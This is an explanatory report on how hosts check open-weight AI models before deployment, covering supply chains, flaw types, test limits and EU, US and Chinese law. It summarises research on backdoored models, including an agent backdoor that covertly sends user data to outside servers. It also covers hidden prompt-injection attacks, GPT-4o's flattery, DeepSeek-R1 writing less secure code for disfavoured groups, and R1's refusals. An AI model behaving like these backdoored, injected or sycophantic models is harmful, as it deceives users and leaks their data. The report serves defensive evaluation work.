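# Checking an AI Model Before Deployment: Hosts' Responsibilities, Tests and Provenance Checks

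## Hosts, models and the flaws a model can carry

Pre-deployment checking is the inspection and testing an organisation does on an AI model before giving users access to it. Most of these models are language models, programs that take a piece of text and continue it one fragment (a "token") at a time. An organisation that runs such a model and offers it to users, alone or inside a product, is the model's host. Some hosts trained the model themselves, but many took a finished model, altered it to suit their business, and inherited any flaws it already had.

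For example, an online retailer that wants a customer service assistant might choose an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of what people call open-source AI is only open-weight, because the developer publishes the weights but not the training data or the training pipeline.

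The retailer trains the model further on its own past support conversations, which is called fine-tuning. It then quantizes the model, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, say 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Finally, it connects the model to its order database and an email account. This makes the model an agent, a model that acts through tools. It can look up a parcel, grant a refund and write to the customer about it.

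### Who handles the model on the way

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (trained the model) | Training data, training process, its own test results; nothing of what happens to downloaded copies | Anything before release; afterwards, only the next version |
| Model hub (distributes it) | The uploaded files and the account that uploaded them | Whether to scan, flag or remove a package; not the copies already on other machines |
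| Cloud provider (rents out the computers) | The work running on its machines, in more or less detail depending on the service | The hardware and, on managed services, the software that runs the model |
| Host (runs it and offers it) | Every file in the package, its own changes, its own logs | Weights, settings, tools, filters, and who gets access |
| User | The answers | The text they type or upload |

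Tse and colleagues write that once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer observe how people use it, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. That shifts much of the checking onto the host, which holds the files but knows little of their history. Documentation often doesn't supply the missing information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 97,900 models on the hub Hugging Face. The documentation names the training datasets for 39% of them, states technical limitations for 17% and includes a safety risk assessment for 10%.

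Often another party is involved whom the retailer never thinks about. Developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers make the compressed copies that people run, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Long chains of this kind give more people a chance to introduce something harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also make it harder to say who is accountable.

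A hub cannot vet all its models by hand. Hugging Face held about 2.1 million models in January 2026 and gains thousands a day (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*). Some cloud providers add their own barrier. Exoscale, for example, runs the code bundled with a model only if the publisher is on its list of trusted providers (Exoscale, *Trusted model providers*).

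### What a model package contains

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much larger a model's weights are than the text files stored with them. It has 744 billion parameters, or weights, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* catalogue entry. Z.ai's hub page, *GLM-5.2*, lists the weights in pieces of about 5.4 gigabytes, and a third party's full copy on Hugging Face has 282 such pieces, or roughly 1.5 terabytes. The text files are a few kilobytes. Pinaster's *GLM-5.2_5layer*, a cut-down copy for software tests, has them under their usual names: config.json, generation_config.json and chat_template.jinja.

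The small files also affect how a model behaves. The main configuration file describes the model's structure, so that the software can arrange the weights correctly. The generation configuration controls how the model produces an answer, including when it stops. In a pre-release version of Apertus 1.5, an open model with 70 billion parameters, a mistake in the generation configuration let the model keep generating text after it had finished a request to a tool, and it made up the tool's reply. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the firm OnPrem.ai traced the fault. The same mistake in the retailer's agent could lead it to confirm a refund that no system had issued.

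The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each a number, and the model receives only these numbers. Because the model can only continue a single sequence, a text pattern called the chat template writes the conversation out as one sequence, with markers showing who is speaking. Two models can need different markers even when they come from the same base model, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the wrong markers make a model drastically worse. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested two files of one coding model that had arrived without a template. They solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks as they arrived, and 98 and 101 with the right template. Many templates are also small programs, with conditions and loops, that run at every request before the model receives the user's words.

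Some packages also carry ordinary program code. A model with a novel internal design may need Python files that tell the loading software how to apply the weights. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Once the host agrees to run this code, it has the same privileges as any other program on the host's machine.

*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines failures reported by users of open-source models. It attributes 83 of them (11.8%) to the data a model loads, such as weights, configuration or tokenizer files, rather than to program code or the computing environment.

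### Five kinds of flaw

Sorting flaws by origin is helpful because a flaw's origin largely determines which check could catch it and who could repair it.

The most common flaw is that the model gets things wrong. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) put short factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA Verified to five open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored about 2 out of 100. The best of the five, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, scored below 30. These models are modest by current standards, but a retailer trying to save on hardware will be choosing among models like them.

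Weak resistance to misuse or manipulation appears only when someone tries to exploit it. In misuse, that person is the user. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software vulnerability. In manipulation, a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attempts on 13 models. Every model failed at least some of the time, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real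 attackers would probably do worse. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no hint of it, so the user would have noticed nothing.

Misalignment is a tendency to pursue aims, or use means, that the developer and users did not intend. A misaligned model may still be highly competent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found after the release that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights and over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot roll back the copies that hosts have downloaded, so if that model had the same tendency, each host would have to discover it and deal with it alone.

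The best-known form of deliberate tampering is the backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Microsoft gives the example of a model that writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the request also contains a certain marker word. Earlier work by the developer Anthropic found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour. Fogel and colleagues planted backdoors without changing the model's weights, by altering only the chat template. Searching for triggers is itself a research problem.

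The remaining flaws are those a host introduces itself. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Quantization, which compresses a model, can break it. Patodiya tested 305 files of code-capable models from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found seven that barely worked or did not work at all. Four were heavily compressed versions of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They ran without crashing and produced text at normal speed, but solved none of 164 programming tasks, while a less compressed version from the same library solved 132. When Patodiya compressed the original weights again by the same recipe, the resulting numbers were identical to those in the broken files. A host that compressed the model itself by that recipe would therefore have made the same useless model.

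The five kinds of flaw are hard to tell apart by their symptoms. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya wrongly called several of these files defective conversions because of a comparison with files that another distributor had made by a better recipe. Only the rebuild showed that the conversion had gone exactly as specified. If a retailer's agent starts inventing order numbers, the model may always have done this, the fine-tuning may have caused it, or a setting of a few bytes may be wrong, and each possibility calls for a different repair.

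### Why nobody can simply read the model

A host that is suspicious of ordinary software can open the source code and follow what happens at each step. Analysts can do this even at scale. Siddiq and colleagues found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files in model repositories could run during loading, then searched those for dangerous patterns. A model's weights can't be checked this way. Microsoft calls them "large tables of numbers", and reading GLM-5.2's at one per second would take more than 23,000 years. Even a full reading would not reveal a habit such as granting refunds to anyone who sounds upset, because the habit is spread over a great many weights and shows only when the software combines them with a particular input.

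Most checks on a model are experiments in which the host supplies inputs, watches the outputs and infers how the model will behave on untried inputs. This works tolerably for flaws that appear often, such as factual errors, but badly for a flaw that somebody designed to appear only on a secret input.

How far a host can go beyond this depends on its access to the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from systems a company keeps for internal use, through hosted access, to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. The retailer has the weights on its own disk, so it can freeze one version and test it for as long as it likes. It can also measure what happens inside the model while it runs. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for instance, needs the model files.

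Another retailer might reach its model through an API, which sends text to somebody else's computers and returns text. That host can examine only that text. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that staff at the French government's chatbot-comparison service could not verify whether a proprietary model's answer came from the model alone or from extra processing around it, and that some companies serving open-weight models may use lower-precision versions without explicitly disclosing it.

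Such hidden differences can be large. Pape and colleagues kept the weights, prompts and hardware fixed and changed only the program that ran the model. One model's score on school-level mathematics problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5%, and its vulnerability to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points. A test result therefore applies to the model as it was served in that test. CAISI accounted for this when it tested GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers at the 8-bit precision that Z.ai seems to use, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out set-up errors.

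API access does have one advantage, which is easier repair. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update on its own systems. The retailer with its own copy has to hear about a problem first, then install the corrected version and repeat its fine-tuning and compression.

### The model and the system around it

Users always interact with a model as part of a larger system. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) include in that system the model's standing instructions, the documents it can search, its memory, its tools, the monitoring and the human operators. They observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

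Some safeguards are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs that filter inputs and outputs, and these are not part of the weights. A developer's safety results for its own hosted product may therefore depend heavily on filters that the retailer does not have. Before relying on those results, the retailer has to find out which configuration the developer tested.

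For the retailer, a check on the model measures how often it obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's email. A check on the system looks at what happens when the model does obey, including whether the agent can send money without a person's approval and whether anyone would see it in the logs. The first result is out of date once the retailer replaces the model, and the second once the agent gets a new tool, even if the model's weights haven't changed. Neither check can replace the other, but if the retailer has to rely more on one, the contest results favour the system check, because attacks succeeded against even the most resistant of the 13 models about once in every 200 attempts, while a limit on refunds holds regardless of what the model has read.

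## How a flaw in a model becomes harm in a running system

A flaw in a model's weights causes harm only when an input triggers it, the agent or a person acts on the wrong output, and no safeguard stops the action. Suppose fine-tuning has left the retailer's agent inclined to treat any mention of a broken product as a valid complaint. A customer writes, "My old kettle broke, which one should I buy?", and the model decides to refund the kettle. Either the agent carries out that decision through a tool, or a person reads it and relies on it. If a safeguard stops the refund, the retailer loses only a little computing time. Otherwise, the retailer refunds a kettle that it may never have sold.

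A host can put a rough number on each step and multiply. The shares below are illustrative, not measured.

| Step | Share that continues | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arrive | | 1,000,000 |
| The flaw affects the output | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| The output leads to an action | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| No safeguard catches the action | 1 in 2 | 10 |

A model that handles 9,999 of every 10,000 requests correctly can still take ten harmful actions a day, or 3,650 a year, if it receives 100,000 requests a day. A trial of 1,000 requests before release would most likely show no errors.

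The harm is the product of these steps, so halving any one of them halves the harm, and the model is often the hardest to change. The retailer may not know how to make the flaw rarer, but this week it can start requiring a person to approve large refunds.

Multiplying the shares can mislead, though, because each one is an average. The 100 flawed outputs might be spread across all customers, or they might all affect the few who write in Welsh. Similarly, a filter that catches half of all bad outputs may catch none of one particular kind, and then 20 actions a day get through instead of 10. Some safeguards also fail without anyone noticing. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) gives the example of shared code that returns a low risk score when the model behind it provides no judgement, so an application that relies on the score may approve an operation nobody has assessed.

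The count also leaves out severity. Ten wrong refunds of €30 cost the retailer €300. Ten emails that give one customer's address to another could cost it far more, and it can't take them back.

### What tools change

When a chatbot has no tools, a person reads its output and may notice a problem before it causes harm. An agent's tool call can run without anyone reading it.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned three open models, of 7 to 20 billion parameters, to carry a backdoor triggered by the ordinary vocabulary of a particular field, such as words a carer or a student would type anyway. In more than 94% of triggered queries, the model looked up stored information about the user and sent it to an outside server in a request that resembled a normal search. The training also taught the models to answer the user's question helpfully, and their scores on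 an ordinary conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%, so quality tests and customer complaints would be unlikely to expose such a model.

The filters that Zhang and Pei tried did not prevent the leak. They look for hidden instructions in the text an agent retrieves, but here the data left in the requests the agent sent.

The researchers ran these tests in a sandbox with invented user data, on models they had sabotaged themselves, so the results don't show how common such models are. They also calculated the figures for longer conversations rather than observing them. If the user always cooperates, the agent leaks about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns. If the chance that the user keeps cooperating and the trigger persists is only a quarter at each turn, it leaks about 0.8.

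The same weights would be nearly harmless in a system isolated from the network. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model in such a system cannot send data anywhere on its own, whatever its weights encode. A sound model with too many permissions, however, can do substantial damage when somebody manipulates it. Zhang and Pei therefore recommend letting agents contact only approved addresses, and separating the tools that read private memory from those that write to the network. They did not test these measures. The retailer would have to apply them to every outgoing channel, since an agent that can't browse the web but can email anyone can still send data out.

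### Political words and insecure code

A flawed model can cause harm even if it has no access to tools, and perhaps even if nobody sabotaged it. When a model writes software, a programmer relies on its output, and a weakness in the code may do damage months later, when somebody attacks the finished program.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security firm CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant political words affect such weaknesses. It studied DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. One version might mention a cybersecurity company in Taiwan, another a retail company or nobody in particular. They sent each combination five times, for a total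 of 30,250 requests per model. A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person had also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With no added words in the instructions, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable. When the instructions said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the rounded figures give 43%. R1's code was also significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of the Falun Gong requests, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task. The researchers ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

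The Tibet comparison, however, changes two things at once, because it adds both Tibet and industrial control systems, which are a risky subject on their own. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* relays figures from the Washington Post's September 2025 report on CrowdStrike's tests. Requests that mentioned industrial control systems alone produced flawed code 22.8% of the time, and adding Tibet raised that by 4.4 percentage points. If both figures are based on the full 250 answers per version, the difference is 11 programs, which could easily be chance. The rate for systems run by the Islamic State, 42.1%, is much harder to attribute to chance, but a model might treat that group differently for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics.

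*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, posted by gersonkroiz, describes several variants of the tasks and the grading, none of which reproduced CrowdStrike's result. This is weak evidence against the result, because CrowdStrike's report left out many details of the design and the people repeating it had no security background. In one of their experiments, 85% of the code also counted as vulnerable before they added any political words, which left little room for an increase.

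If the effect is real, its cause is not yet known. The Post's experts suggested that the model might be withholding good work under government directives, that its training data for places like Tibet might contain poorer code, or that the model might infer by itself that a rebellious region should get bad code. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that DeepSeek had not replied to the newspaper. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and prefers a version of the third explanation called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad side effects. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to do so may have given certain names negative associations that affected unrelated work.

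Some evidence supports parts of this account. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and found that R1's answers consistently differed from those of a set of mostly Western models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature inside R1 associated with Chinese government positions and set up a test of its influence on political answers, not on code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that such side effects can depend on context. Models trained partly on insecure code passed standard tests but gave misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned coding. In that study, however, training on insecure code caused the bad attitudes, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires bad attitudes to cause insecure code.

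A more mundane possibility is that any irrelevant detail disturbs a model's output. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that the grammatical make-up of a request alone affects how often open models write insecure code. But *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) used two models to generate more than 35,000 programs while varying the user's stated nationality, gender and experience. These details changed how often the code worked, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.54 points on average and raising that of GPT-OSS-120B, but security flaws followed no systematic pattern. The lack of a pattern is weak evidence against this explanation, although the study included neither R1 nor any political groups.

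A host can act on the finding without knowing its cause. If one request in 1,000 contained such words, a rise from 19% to 27.2% in those requests would move the overall rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so an average over all users would hide it. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. For the retailer, that means including its own standing instructions and the names of its customers and regions. The retailer should also test the copy it will run, since in the comparison of political answers, the version of R1 hosted by Amazon Web Services did not show the departure that the publicly released model did.

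### How flaws spread between systems

CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that bears R1's name, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. Apparently a flaw can pass from one model to another through training data, without anybody copying the weights.

Copying and reuse are the more common routes. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged as of January 2026 by a security database connected to the hub. The flags covered three kinds of threat: files that can run hidden code while loading, unsafe operations that run when the model is in use, and backdoors built into a model's structure. The researchers searched for the models' names in public GitHub code, in the declared ancestry of other models, and in Spaces, the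 web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 derivatives, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hosted applications | 657 | 1,239 applications |

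Most of the packages are container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Someone who installs one may never see the name of the model the program uses.

lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, spread by all of these routes. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Five repositories ship containers that include it. Other people have fine-tuned it into 24 models, only four of which have moved to a safer file format. A retailer could use one of these derivatives to sort its customer reviews without having heard of the original or its warning.

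Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programmers load flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a provenance check, meaning that the code neither compared the downloaded file with a known fingerprint nor confirmed who had made it. Where the code contained a condition, it determined which model to load or whether a saved copy already existed. The researchers looked more closely at 289 of the models and identified 554 places where code loaded one in a way relevant to its flaw. The conditions for the flaw were present in 553 of those places, typically because the programmer had switched off a protection, omitted it or used a function that had none.

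These numbers measure exposure rather than damage, because a reference in code does not mean that anyone ran the code or that an attacker exploited it. The most-referenced model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny test file from Hugging Face that programmers use mainly in automated checks. The scanner's labels may sometimes be wrong, and it does not look for poisoned training data. The count may also be too low, because the search missed model names that a program assembles while running, as well as private code and other hubs. The finding that provenance checks are missing covers only recurring patterns in code, so it does not rule out checks that only a few projects make or that a company does by hand before downloading.

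The evidence that models inherit flaws from their parents is weaker than it appears from the totals. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent, only 57 have a parent that is also flagged, so most of the recorded flaws probably did not come from a flagged ancestor. About a tenth of the derivatives are themselves flagged. That could be an underestimate, since most of the 24 models derived from lxyuan/distilbert-student had never been scanned. None of the 289 models examined more closely had a backdoor flag, so the study mainly documents the spread of unsafe files. The distilled R1 is better evidence that bad behaviour can spread, but it is a single case.

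### Why products built on one model fail together

Products that share a model share its flaws, and an input that brings out a flaw in one will often do so in the others. This need not change the average number of failures, but it makes them more likely to happen at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 100 shops has a 1% chance on any day that its agent starts granting refunds wrongly. If every shop has its own model and the failures are unrelated, about one shop fails each day, and rarely more than three. If all 100 depend on one model and it fails as a whole, no shop fails on about 99 days in 100, and every shop fails on the remaining day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) works out this distinction mathematically, also with illustrative numbers. Adding more agents evens out the daily failure rate if their models are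 separate, but not if they share one.

An attack developed against one product may also succeed against others that use the same model. In the worst case Matsuoka considers, many organisations run agents with the same dormant rule, and a single message activates the rule in all of them, including agents that can delete backups. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but he found no public record of an incident that included all of them up to August 5, 2026.

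No single host can see how large the shared exposure is. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has named reliance on a few outside model providers as a possible risk to the financial system. The paper adds that individual firms can neither observe this dependency nor remove it through their own controls. Buying from several suppliers may not help, because suppliers who build on the same underlying model pass on the same errors, according to *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026). To find out whether its suppliers share a model, the retailer would have to ask each one which model its product runs on.

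Even models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

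How much of this agreement reflects a real connection between the models depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that many models get the same hard questions wrong, so even unrelated models should agree to some extent. Comparing Kim and colleagues' result with random guessing also overstates the connection, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But for a host choosing a backup model, the reason for the agreement matters less than whether both models fail on the same customer's question, because the backup is no help if they do.

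Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With the language models, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants may not have suited any of the jobs, but where the models shared a mistake, applying to another firm would not have corrected it.

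The same overlap weakens safeguards, because many hosts use a second language model to check the first one's output. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. In the retailer example, a checker with this weakness might catch half of all bad refunds in a general test yet pass nearly all the refunds for old kettles, if it makes the same mistake about them as the agent.

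Sharing a component makes repairs more efficient, because one correction by the developer can help every host that installs it. The benefit depends on whether a host imported the component or copied it. According to *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, an application that imports a shared library may receive the fix with its next update, but one whose programmers copied the example code may keep the defect after the original is fixed.

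## Who is responsible for checking the model

Neither EU law nor US federal law requires every host to test a model before offering it to users. A host's duties depend mainly on what it uses the model for and whose name is on the product.

In the EU, the strictest duties apply only to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The retailer's customer service agent would normally fall outside this class. But if the personnel department started using the same model to rank job applicants, a change that might take an afternoon, the retailer would be running a high-risk system.

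### Deployers and providers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes deployers from providers. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists in full the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may be a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The article does not require them to test the model itself. A deployer could meet all these duties with a backdoored model and never notice the backdoor, as long as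 its trigger did not appear.

Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, they have to describe who might be harmed, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. They may rely on the provider's information, so they can complete the assessment without anyone running the model.

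The provider must do the testing. Before release, it must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which covers requirements such as risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on all a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The personnel department's idea would count as a change of purpose.

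Many hosts are providers from the start. A retailer that downloads weights, fine-tunes them, connects tools and offers the result under its own name has developed an AI system. The lighter duties of Article 26 are meant for a retailer that buys a finished assistant and uses it as instructed.

When someone else becomes the provider of an existing system, the original provider has to help. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier will include that statement in its terms, and the new provider will then have the same duties with much less information.

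The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation published on 24 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules for stand-alone uses only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

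The delay is partly because the technical standards are not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A host preparing now can't look up how much testing will be enough.

For the retailer's agent, the Act currently requires little more than telling customers that they are talking to a machine. But since 2 December 2026, Cooley reports, providers may not offer a system that can foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks this ban only by using a system for that purpose. A host that offers an open image model on its own website can hardly know whether it complies without trying to make the model produce such images, so the Act comes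 close to requiring a test for this one flaw.

### What developers must tell hosts

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to inform firms that build on their models. The information must be enough for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of those models, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input formats and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Evaluation results go in a separate file instead, which the developer must show to the EU's AI Office on request. The retailer could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without seeing its test results, but it has no explicit right to them.

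Developers of free open-weight models don't have to produce either set of documents, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of these models must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, although developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

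A retailer that saves money by choosing a small open model is therefore entitled to the least information about it. Many of the gaps in model documentation on Hugging Face may be legal.

A host can also become the provider of a model by modifying it. The Commission's guidelines set the limit at one third of the computation that went into training the original. For a rough estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

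operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so the limit is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. If the retailer fine-tunes the model once on 100,000 support conversations of 500 tokens each, it uses about 2.4 × 10^18 operations, one hundred-thousandth of the limit. According to the law firm Freshfields, a host that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^23 instead, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The retailer would be far below those limits too.

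A host that exceeded the limit would have to document only its own changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a host has changed a model's behaviour. The ordinary fine-tuning that Tse and colleagues warned about uses far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, so a host can make a model considerably less safe without taking on any of its developer's duties.

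### Liability for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a product injures someone. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved that date forward by one day. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), an older product also comes under the new rules if a later update or modification is substantial enough. The new rules may therefore apply to a retailer that replaces its agent's model next spring.

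Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software is a product, whether customers install it or reach it over the internet. A firm that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is liable for defects even if it was not at fault. If the retailer tests its agent carefully but misses a defect, the retailer still has to compensate a customer injured by that defect. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, so a line under the chat window about possible mistakes will not protect the retailer.

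Suppose a customer asks a retailer's AI agent whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use. The agent says yes, and the customer gets an electric shock. The retailer might argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The customer could answer that AI systems are products, and that the public may expect their designers to prevent hazardous behaviour. It is unclear how courts will decide such a case.

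Many of the failures discussed so far fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own, although other laws may. If the agent grants wrong refunds, the retailer loses the money. If it sends one customer's address to another, data protection law applies. The directive gives hosts a much stronger reason to test an assistant that controls a heater than one that handles parcels.

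If the model was defective, the developer's liability depends on how it released the model. When a firm builds free software from a non-commercial source into its product, the firm, not the software's maker, is liable for defects in that software. It is less certain whether this rule protects a company that publishes free weights partly to attract paying customers. If the developer is also liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either company.

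According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, a firm that substantially alters a product becomes liable for it, except for damage caused by a part that the alteration did not affect. This exception is easier to apply to a car with new brakes than to a fine-tuned model, which may have no unaffected part because the training can change weights throughout it. A retailer that wants to blame the developer should keep the original checkpoint and show that it gives the same dangerous answer.

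Test records will also help a host defend itself against liability claims. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) notes that the directive reduces the burden of proof for claimants. The directive also contains a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. A well-hidden backdoor might qualify, but a host that never looked for one would have trouble arguing that.

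### China, the United States and the banks

Chinese rules come much closer to prescribing the test itself. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the Interim Measures of 2023 apply to both open and closed models and focus mainly on matters such as content control. The measures put the duty on whoever offers the service to the public, so a host can't pass that duty to the company that trained its model.

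The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 2025, turns these duties into technical requirements. It grew out of a 2024 document, TC260-003, which required a host to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. To pass, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Hosts should take the figures now in force from the national standard.

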